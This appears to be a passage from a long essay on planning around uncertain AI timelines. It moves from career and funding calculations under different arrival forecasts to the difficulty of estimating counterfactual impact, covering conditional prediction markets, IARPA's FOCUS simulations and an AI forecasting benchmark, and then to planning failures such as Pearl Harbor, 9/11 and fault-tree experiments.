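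But this row contributes little to the final gap. Most of Taylor's difference between 2035 and 2045 comes from the last condition, and most of MacAskill's comes from the one about values. Taylor calls the numbers for both conditions "illegible guesses". The two also disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be in the first two scenarios. That doesn't affect the break-even point, which depends only on the ratio between scenarios. Their ratios are similar, but this is weak confirmation because they discussed the arguments with each other. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They consider including V more important than their estimates of it.

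V may need another correction, based on Trammell's argument. It describes an average world without a takeover, but someone working against takeover should use the value of the worlds their work would save. Taylor reasons that a society that gets through a sudden, early transition has shown competence, and this raises the 2027 estimate. But a society that got through only because of a last push from outside has shown less competence, so preventing an early takeover is probably worth somewhat less than the table implies.

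### A master's degree and four multipliers

The same reasoning applies to career decisions. In *Timelines to what?* (Multiplier, 2026), a post for the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Levin asks whether someone should take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a junior policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable through 2036, after which it would make no difference. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally valuable, because seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value.

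Levin thinks a single arrival date is the wrong input, because important decisions will come both before and after any milestone. Levin instead uses rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed in conversation for how the importance of those decisions is spread over time. Levin then multiplies each period by the leverage a person has in it (3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 afterwards) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column repeats the calculation with gentler multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3:

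| Period | Importance of decisions | Levin's multipliers | Gentler multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

A student who takes a degree gives up the first period and gains 40% in the next two. Without multipliers, the gain is 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18 and the loss is 15, so the degree is worth taking. With Levin's multipliers, the loss triples to 45, and starting work at once is much better.

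Levin admits that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024. With the gentler set, the period after 2036 becomes the most important of the four instead of the least. The job still beats the degree, but narrowly, because the degree loses 22.5 and gains 18. The job is better as long as the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 1.2. To break even, the degree would have to improve the student's work by 33% with no multiplier, by 50% with the gentler one, and by 100% with Levin's.

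### Why early dates might offer more leverage, and why late ones might

Levin takes the case for a high early multiplier from Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each of them makes more of a difference. If it arrives late, world leaders will probably have started to take notice and earlier efforts will have had time to produce results. Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, because we probably know which companies and countries will build the technology, roughly how it will work and who will be in office.

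Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from a plan for early arrival to a plan for late arrival is easier than the reverse. Someone who planned for 2028 still has time to change plans if AI has not arrived by then, whereas someone who planned for 2045 has no time to do so if it arrives in 2028. However, some work, such as building a movement, cannot be left until the end.

Delaney also shows that people may disagree about which date to plan for because they disagree about risk. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely will expect most of the danger to be in unusually early scenarios, where nobody is ready, and will want to work on those. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may see the early scenarios as hopeless and focus on later ones, where there is a real chance of success. Both want to work on the contested world, but they expect it at different dates. Delaney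 tentatively suggests planning for the date by which there is only a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for slow projects. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because he feared AI would come too soon, but he now counts it among the best things he has done. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009, has more than 10,000 members. Both projects succeeded, so they show how much slow projects can achieve but not how often they succeed. Ord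 also accepts that work on AI risk is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

### The same sums with the forecasts of November 2026

Much of this reasoning predates a sharp change in the forecasts. In early November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%.

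Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their date for the AI researcher varies by method. A model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gives February 2027, while extending the trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gives mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly moved as of August.

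Others moved in the same direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but now expects it by 2030. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down.

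Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a chance of around 20% that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very far with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that it can. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some evidence for slower progress. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and their length is growing more slowly.

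Two hypothetical planners show how these forecasts affect the earlier advice. Both simplify by treating the various milestones as a single event.

| Arrival | Planner who follows the AI Futures Project | Planner who follows Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 75% | 20% |
| 2029–2040 | 20% | 30% |
| After 2040 | 5% | 50% |

The first column is one possible interpretation of "likely in 2027", and the second follows from Erdil's two figures. The three periods here represent Forethought's scenarios.

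For the first planner, early arrival is 3.75 times as likely as arrival in the middle period. After adjusting for the higher value of the future in the middle period, early arrival still deserves 2.4 to 2.9 times as much weight. Researchers should therefore still prepare for an early date, even if they would be no more effective then. Funders should still focus on the middle period only if their money would reduce the risk at least 2.4 times as much in that period. That is possible, given how much harder it is to spend money well in a hurry, but the middle period is no longer the default choice for funders.

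A planner who follows Erdil gets the opposite pattern. The advice to funders still holds, and researchers should prepare for an early date only if they could reduce the risk about twice as much in that scenario as in the middle period. Leverage in the earliest scenario has also shrunk since Forethought published its note in January 2026, because the end of 2027 was almost two years away then and is thirteen months away now.

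Forethought's advice to people who want to improve the future depends even more on the forecast. The first planner thinks early arrival is 15 times as likely as arrival after 2040. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 40% with early arrival, late arrival could raise it to at most 100%, a factor of 2.5. For the late scenario to matter as much as the early one, the future would also have to be six times as easy to improve. Taylor and MacAskill were unsure that it would be any easier. This planner should drop the 2045 scenario as a main target, while the one who follows Erdil can keep it.

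Levin's advice against the degree holds up better. Suppose the first planner thinks 40% of the important decisions will come before 2029 and another 40% by the end of 2036. To be worthwhile, the degree would have to double the value of the student's work, even without an early multiplier. If the second planner's figures are 8% and 30%, a 40% improvement is enough unless the early multiplier is above 1.5. A slow project such as Ord's book keeps about 70% of its value on Erdil's dates but only about 20% on the first planner's, where its full value would have to be about five times that of a quicker project.

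Few people can be sure which planner is right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and rejects plans that need more time than that as well as plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without one. The master's degree provides a fairly good fallback. Levin notes that it stays useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029, whereas researchers planning for a distant date have to guess what kind of AI people will be building by then.

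## How accurately counterfactuals can be forecast

People who plan for advanced AI have to estimate both when it will arrive and how much their own work will reduce the risk. By the 2040s, we should know whether the AI Futures Project or Ege Erdil gave the more accurate arrival date, but nobody will ever observe what the risk would have been without one researcher's work. This makes it hard to tell who estimates impact well, and easy to answer a slightly different question without noticing.

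### Observing a treaty and bringing one about

P(Y) is the overall chance of an outcome Y, such as a war. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y when we observe X, such as a treaty. P(Y | do(X)), the interventional probability, is the chance of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about. A planner needs the interventional probability, but historical records mostly supply P(Y | X).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, two rival states may sign an arms treaty. A war scare occurs in 400 of these worlds, and the states sign in three quarters of them. The other 600 worlds are calm, and the states sign in one sixth of them.

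| Worlds | Treaties | Wars after a treaty | No treaty | Wars without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War scare (400) | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Calm (600) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 400 | 125 (31%) | 600 | 100 (17%) |

The treaty makes war less likely in both kinds of world. But war follows 31% of treaties and 17% of cases without one, so a historian who simply counted cases would conclude that treaties nearly double the risk. This happens because states mostly sign when they are already close to war.

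Now suppose a mediator could secure the treaty in every world. War would break out in 40% of the 400 tense worlds and 5% of the 600 calm ones, for a total of 190 wars, or 19%. If the mediator blocked the treaty in every world, there would be 260 wars, or 26%. Securing the treaty therefore cuts the risk of war by seven percentage points.

Write z for the state of the world, tense or calm. The two calculations are then

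P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

and they differ only in the weights. Tense worlds make up 75% of the worlds with a treaty but 40% of all worlds. The second formula gives the right answer only if z includes everything that affects both the signing and the risk of war. If cautious leaders are also more likely to sign, for instance, z has to include caution as well. In real diplomacy nobody has a complete list.

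The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk slightly, if at all.

### What conditional markets measure

Some people hope prediction markets can supply the estimates a planner needs. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market refunds all bets unless a specified other event happens. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, suggests comparing the price of a contract on war if troops move with its price if they stay, and using the difference as advice on whether to move them. Futarchy is the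 proposal to make decisions this way.

Traders who knew every figure in the treaty table would price war at 31 cents if the states sign and 17 cents if they do not. Both prices would be correct conditional probabilities, but a government that chose the option with the lower price would reject a treaty that makes war less likely.

Dynomight describes how this could happen to Tesla's board. Traders might think that a successor would run the company slightly better than Elon Musk, and still bet on a lower share price if the board's chair fires him. They may have heard a rumour that she hates him, and firing him would suggest that it is true and that she might harm the company in other ways. In an earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight makes the same point about a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine, since leaders aggressive enough to declare one might also send tanks.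 Hanson calls the problem *Decision Selection Bias*.

If the market makes the decision, nobody's private motives can affect the choice, but the prices can still be misleading. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Traders who expect to learn during the week which way B always lands will pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and they will get their money back.

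In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that B's price would be far from 59 cents. He blames the order of events: traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. In one version that he discusses, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what B is. Either is equally likely to happen first, so a trader who pays x for B, while B is in the lead, breaks even when

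½ (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 (1 − x) = 0,

which makes x about 0.74. B then leads A by 14 cents, and if trading ends before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin.

A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the distortion disappears once an option is about to win. Traders can overbid for a drastic treatment, such as amputating a leg, while it is far behind, because they get a refund unless the scans favour it. If it were about to win without that evidence, they would sell. This is a good reply when no news is expected, but it fails in the version with daily draws. There, B is already winning at 74 cents, and traders still have no reason to sell because their profit after a good reveal makes up for their loss if trading ends early.

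One remedy is to tell traders everything the decision-maker knows before they set the final price. Suppose the states in the treaty example announced whether there was a war scare. During a scare, war would trade at 40 cents with the treaty and 50 cents without it. In calm times, it would trade at 5 cents with the treaty and 10 cents without it. These are the right comparisons. But governments considering a treaty often rely on secret intelligence, which they would be reluctant to publish.

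Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. In a passage that vin quotes in a comment, Hanson calls this very effective but expensive. To reduce the expense, he suggests a lottery that rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. Suppose a lottery blocked 5% of the treaties that states were about to sign, and a separate market paid out only on those cases. War would follow 40% of the blocked treaties and 31% of those signed. The gap of about nine points is the true effect of the treaty among states that want one. It is larger than the seven-point average because most of those states are in a war scare. This could work for routine policies, but few cabinets would let a lottery cancel a peace treaty.

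Dynomight proves that no payout rule will always lead traders to bid what they believe if a market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Their returns cannot depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like other observational statistics.

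### Lessons from a single history

The Brier score grades ordinary forecasts by averaging the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, so a forecaster who gives war a 30% chance scores 0.09 if there is peace and 0.49 if there is war. But once states have signed a treaty, a forecast of what would have happened without it has no outcome to compare it with. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), which tests computer forecasts of data series under invented conditions, has the same problem with real data. The researchers can generate the true result under the invented condition for synthetic data, but for real data they enter the symbol for an empty set in its place.

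People draw confident conclusions about such cases anyway. After the Cold War, conservatives were sure that it would have continued without Ronald Reagan, and liberals were sure that the Soviet Union would have collapsed at about the same time without him. In 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock compares this to running a clinical trial and making up the data for the control group.

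Hindsight bias also distorts judgement: people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and to misremember their forecasts accordingly. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that people had disagreed completely about where Reagan's policies were leading, yet they all claimed to be able to explain the outcome once it was known. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), forecasters whose predictions fail also have two standard defences: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually.

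These habits affect the "lessons learned" reviews that armies, hospitals and companies hold after a failure. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, points out in its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) that such lessons are usually counterfactual forecasts. If reviewers conclude that analysts would have avoided a mistake by double-checking their assumptions, they are describing events that nobody observed. IARPA found little research on whether such lessons are accurate, and therefore little reason to believe they usually are. Its later summary of the programme goes further, stating that research in several disciplines has found experience-based best practices to be generally ineffective.

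The treaty example shows how easily a review can go wrong even without bias. Peace follows 275 of the 400 treaties, and war follows the other 125. Without a treaty, those 400 worlds would have had 160 wars, so if treaties never cause wars, they prevented 35. A diplomat who claims that a treaty prevented a war whenever peace follows it is right about 13% of the time. If treaties sometimes provoke wars, they must also prevent more than 35, and the diplomat is right more often. Even a perfect randomised trial could not show how much more often, because it would reveal only the difference between the number of wars prevented and the number provoked.

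### The FOCUS programme

IARPA's solution was to ask about simulated worlds, which researchers could rerun. In FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings), participants read the history of one such world and estimated what would have happened if something had been different. The researchers then checked the estimates by running the simulation many times with and without the change.

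Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in 2019, which used four simulations. One was *Civilization V*, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. For one question, participants received a 57-page report on 500 turns of play, in which the Inca had become the strongest power. They had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The other simulations were a blind version of chess; CritterWorld, a world of spreading species; and PurplePox, an epidemic.

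Four teams took part:

| Team | Participants | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 30 "superforecasters", chosen for their records in earlier tournaments | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Members of the public who had passed intelligence and personality tests | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | Participants using the company's own method | About the same |
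| Mercyhurst University (control) | Students of intelligence analysis with no extra training | – |

The superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year, and won three of the five *Civilization* rounds and every round of the other simulations. They usually began with how often an outcome occurred in general. IARPA let them run 50 ordinary games of *Civilization*, each with six players, which gave them 300 examples of how a civilisation might develop. It did not let them rerun a game with the change in question. Tetlock, who helped to lead the team, said that this put them in much the same position as a real analyst, who has correlations but cannot rerun history.

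Knowing the subject did not guarantee accuracy. Tetlock found that some people who knew *Civilization V* very well forecast badly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. In PurplePox, the hardest simulation, participants saw data from one county of a fictional island and had to estimate the effect of early school closures on the whole island. The superforecasters found it helpful to consult epidemiologists, but the epidemiologists' own forecasts were "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

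These results show that people differ in how well they estimate counterfactuals, at least in simulations, but the reasons are less clear. The superforecasters had been selected for accuracy and also had a good method, experienced players on the team and outside experts to consult. Raytheon's result is somewhat better evidence that a method can help people without a record of accuracy, but its volunteers had also passed tests of qualities associated with accurate forecasting.

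Little has been published since about how accurate the participants were. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports on a later Raytheon exercise in which teams of three answered 18 questions each after 12 hours of analysis. Averaging each person's earlier and later forecasts improved the team's error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes worsened it by 0.0019. That difference is very small, but the exercise gives no evidence that people who were more accurate about what happened were also better at judging what would have happened. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes the Charles River method, a five-stage process in which analysts work out several possible explanations before they forecast. IARPA's summary credits FOCUS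 with making analysts better at learning from the past, but gives no figures.

### Copying and altering a saved game

Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters in FOCUS, later helped build a similar test for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. For interventional questions, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing in the copy, and let it continue. In one set of tests they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

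Each model forecast the same events twice, once without information about the change and once with it. The researchers defined "gain" as how much closer the informed forecast came to what happened in the altered game than the uninformed one did. All nine models had positive average gains, from +0.029 to +0.057 for the republic and from +0.013 to +0.062 for the gold.

A positive gain shows that information about the change improved a model's forecasts of the altered world, but not that the model accurately estimated how much difference the change made. Suppose a model gives a treasury a 40% chance of passing some threshold, and raises this to 60% when given information about the gold. If the treasury passes the threshold in the altered game, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, even if the treasury would have passed it without the gold and the gold therefore had no effect on the answer.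 Measuring skill at estimating impact would require scoring the forecast difference between the two games against the actual difference, using many runs of each game because a single pair can differ by luck. Lee and colleagues propose repeated runs as a next step.

They also checked whether a model might be reacting only to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The model was therefore responding to the content of the change, but not necessarily well. To tell whether the information helped, one would also need to score its original forecasts against the outcomes of the altered game.

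The models forecast poorly even without an intervention. The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, and was 0.264 at turn 270. The scores at the two later turns were worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. By the last 60 turns, treasuries fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts about half the time, rather than 10% of the time. All nine models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

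The human comparison involved only ten people, who answered 24 questions about two games without interventions. Their averaged forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the available answers. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas a real rival who learns that a neighbour has 500 extra gold may change strategy altogether, and predicting such reactions is a large part of strategic planning.

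### What a good forecasting record shows

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at counterfactual ones. Suppose two forecasters in the treaty example can both tell a war scare from a calm period. The first knows exactly how much the treaty helps and would advise a government to sign it. The second would not, because he thinks the treaty has no effect, and he gives war a 42.5% chance in every scare and about 9% in every calm period. Over many cases, their Brier scores would be 0.147 and 0.148, so it would take a very long tournament to tell them apart.

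A third forecaster, who knows only that war follows 31% of treaties and 17% of cases without a treaty, would score 0.169, which is better than the 0.174 from always forecasting the overall rate of 22.5%. This forecaster would also advise avoiding treaties.

Forecasting tournaments mostly reward predictions of this kind. Tetlock notes that participants forecast events they cannot control. In a class published by Edge (2015), he added that tournament questions have to be narrow so that the organisers can settle them, whereas policy debates depend on broad questions. On narrow questions, the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty, even about events that many people consider too unusual for probabilities. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, accurate forecasters tend to be good with numbers, open-minded and politically knowledgeable,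 and training improved accuracy by 6–11% a year.

Some skill at ordinary forecasting probably carries over to counterfactuals. A planner has to know how likely a war scare is before working out what a treaty would do, and ordinary forecasting helps estimate that likelihood. The best direct evidence is that the superforecasters did well in FOCUS, which involved counterfactual questions and unfamiliar games. AI models that score better on real-world questions also tend to score better on ordinary Freeciv questions (rank correlation 0.43), but Lee and colleagues did not make the same comparison for the altered games.

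It is less clear how far skill in games carries over to real policy. Tetlock says in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that forecasting training transfers modestly between subjects, and he recommends practising on questions close to the ones that matter. Don Moore, a Berkeley psychologist who worked on the earlier tournaments but not on FOCUS, told Quartz that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may still be overconfident in others. The superforecasters could also start with 300 examples from the same game, while a government considering a new kind of treaty may have only a few loosely similar cases.

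## Why plans leave out the ways they can fail

Forecasters in a tournament answer questions that someone else has written, but planners also have to think of the questions. Skill at estimating probabilities doesn't help with a danger that nobody asks about. Strategists have studied this problem closely since Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

In the classic study, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the RAND Corporation historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of clues to the coming attack, but that these were scattered across agencies, delayed by bureaucracy or kept secret for security. Many were also lost in "noise", signs that were irrelevant or misleading, such as those pointing to a Japanese move into Siberia.

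The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword, blamed a "poverty of expectations". The government was alert, he argued, but it was so busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves that it did not hedge against the real one. In his account, a possibility that planners have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it. They can therefore dismiss a scenario without estimating its probability. In another passage, which SKMurphy (2018) reprints, Schelling adds that the planners who matter are also busy with alliances, budgets and public debate, which lead them to focus on a few vivid dangers.

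Johnson and Madin, in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy*, argue instead that officials knew about the weaknesses and left them alone. Hypothetical dangers do not alarm people, psychological biases favour the status quo, and strong leaders stick to their own policies. Bureaucracies also resist change, and voters rarely reward expensive preparations for something that may never happen. If this explanation is right, the remedy implied by Schelling's, that planners consider more possibilities, would have made little difference.

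### What the commanders at Pearl Harbor had imagined

In January 1941, Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. In this letter, the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), he ranked six dangers by importance and probability, putting bombing from the air first and torpedo planes second, ahead of sabotage and submarines. He thought the defences were adequate against all but the first two. Three days later, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report that Japan planned such an attack. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the government lacked the means to investigate the report, and nobody acted on it.

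On 31 March two senior air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, described the attack in more detail. In the U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), they judged that the most likely and most dangerous attack on the island of Oahu was an air raid from carriers, and that a raid at dawn would probably achieve complete surprise. They also knew that patrolling the sea in every direction every day would reduce the risk. But they had enough planes and crews to do so only for a very short period, so they ruled it out unless intelligence showed that a raid was likely within narrow time limits. If they could have patrolled for ten days, chosen at random from the 251 between the estimate and the attack, they would have had about a 4% chance of covering the right morning.

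By December the commanders were preparing for other dangers. Knox questioned them within days of the attack and reported his findings in the Navy Department's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*. General Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, had mainly feared sabotage, so he had parked his planes close together to make them easier to guard. This also made them easier to bomb. The Navy had mainly prepared for submarines. Neither Short nor Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, thought an air attack at all likely, because Japanese carriers would have to risk meeting a stronger American fleet far from home. Both expected any surprise to come in the Far East.

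There were warnings that morning too. At least half an hour before the attack, a radar operator saw a large group of planes 130 miles to the north. The lieutenant who took his report had heard that an American carrier was at sea, and assumed the planes came from it. A destroyer reported a submarine, but there had been many such reports recently, and the admiral who received this one dismissed it.

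Noise explains these last mistakes fairly well. The shortage of planes fits Johnson and Madin's account, since Knox, Martin and Bellinger had all pointed it out months earlier. But Short could easily have spread out his planes. He bunched them because he was trying to be careful and had underestimated the probability of an attack from the air.

A likely reason, given by the historian John Dower, is that Americans failed to imagine how capable Japan's forces had become and how much its leaders would risk. They had no trouble imagining the war itself. *The Failure of Imagination* (Dower and Hein, 2010) reports that officers at the Naval War College had tested the plan for war with Japan at least 127 times. But Japan was building military aircraft at more than twice the rate the Americans estimated, and Kimmel privately admitted, using a racist slur, that he had never thought the Japanese could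 carry out such an attack so far from home.

Schelling was therefore right that officials mistook the unfamiliar for the improbable, even though some of them had seriously considered an attack on Pearl Harbor. The documents from early 1941 are much better evidence that they had considered it than later recollections are. Secretary of State Cordell Hull, for example, wrote after the attack that he had advised assuming that Japan might rely on surprise (Hull, 1941). His account may well be accurate, but he wrote it knowing what had happened. Even the early documents are famous only because the attack took place, and it is hard to know how many equally serious warnings described events that never happened.

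### Suicide hijacking before September 2001

Sixty years later, the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* again listed a failure of imagination among the causes of a disaster, along with failures of policy, capabilities and management. The commission found that officials had thought of suicide hijackings. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included one among their scenarios for Al Qaeda, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from an exercise about war in Korea.

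The commission mainly complained that nobody took these scenarios further. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise: think about how an enemy might attack, identify the telltale signs, look for them, and prepare defences. They did not apply it to aircraft used as weapons. If they had, they would soon have noticed that the attackers needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, and flight training would have become a warning sign. In August 2001 the director of the CIA received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it changed nothing because nobody had decided in advance what such news would mean.

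The commission acknowledged that the right scenario is easier to pick out with hindsight. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many. He estimated that there were tens of thousands of threat warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who could not have studied every plot in such depth. They would have had to choose which plots to study, using the same judgements of likelihood that had led others to dismiss suicide hijackings.

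Those judgements again depended on what people thought the enemy could do. In *The Failure of Imagination*, an extract published by the History News Network, Dower notes that five months before the attacks, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz dismissed Osama bin Laden as "this little terrorist in Afghanistan".

Such cases are weak evidence of how often planners miss dangers. Johnson and Madin tried to go beyond famous failures by examining seven turning points in American security policy since the Second World War. With a few partial exceptions, all seven followed disasters that the country had neither expected nor prepared for. But a list of turning points leaves out any threat that officials dealt with early and quietly. Experiments avoid this problem, because a researcher can remove known possibilities from a list and see whether participants notice.

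### The missing branches of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that will not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a catch-all for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures in each branch and gave the catch-all 7.8% on average.

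Another group got a tree without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. The first group had given these three branches 39% of failures, so the second group should have put 46.8% in the catch-all, but they put in 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still on the tree. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. Experienced mechanics also gave the catch-all too little probability. A plan that dealt with every cause named on the shorter tree would have seemed to cover 86% of failures, but by the first group's estimates it would have covered 53%.

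People judged a branch of the fault tree to be more important when the researchers split it into two, as the summary of *Fault Trees* notes, although adding detail generally had only small effects.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that people give the catch-all too little. They tested whether people trusted the experimenters to have listed everything important by making the story behind the tree more or less credible. They also tested whether people could think of the missing causes, and whether they were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. They concluded that people underestimate the catch-all mainly because missing causes do not come to mind easily, and partly because they are unsure about the branches. Planners who write their own lists face the same problem, since the causes they left out are harder to recall than the ones they listed.

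Tversky and Koehler developed a general theory of such judgements. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, then the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Naming some of the things a description covers, or "unpacking" it, usually raises its support. Suppose success has a support of 6 and "something goes wrong" has a support of 2, so a planner thinks success is 75% likely. If listing the things that could go wrong raises the support for failure to 4, the planner's estimate falls to 60%, even though the planner already knew everything on the list.

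In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the causes separately, giving heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and all other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Doctors showed a similar pattern in a 1995 study by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in which they read about a patient with abdominal pain. Those who saw only two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" about 50%. Others saw three more diagnoses taken from that category, and gave those three and the remainder a total of about 69%.

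Spelling out possibilities can make estimates less accurate. The Stanford students estimated that unnatural causes accounted for 32% of deaths when they judged them as a single category, and 53% when they judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. The true share was under 10%, so judging the causes separately increased their error. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004, however, that people thought a category less likely when it was illustrated with unusual examples. A planner who lists only far-fetched ways to fail may therefore become more confident in the plan.

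### Late theses and expensive railways

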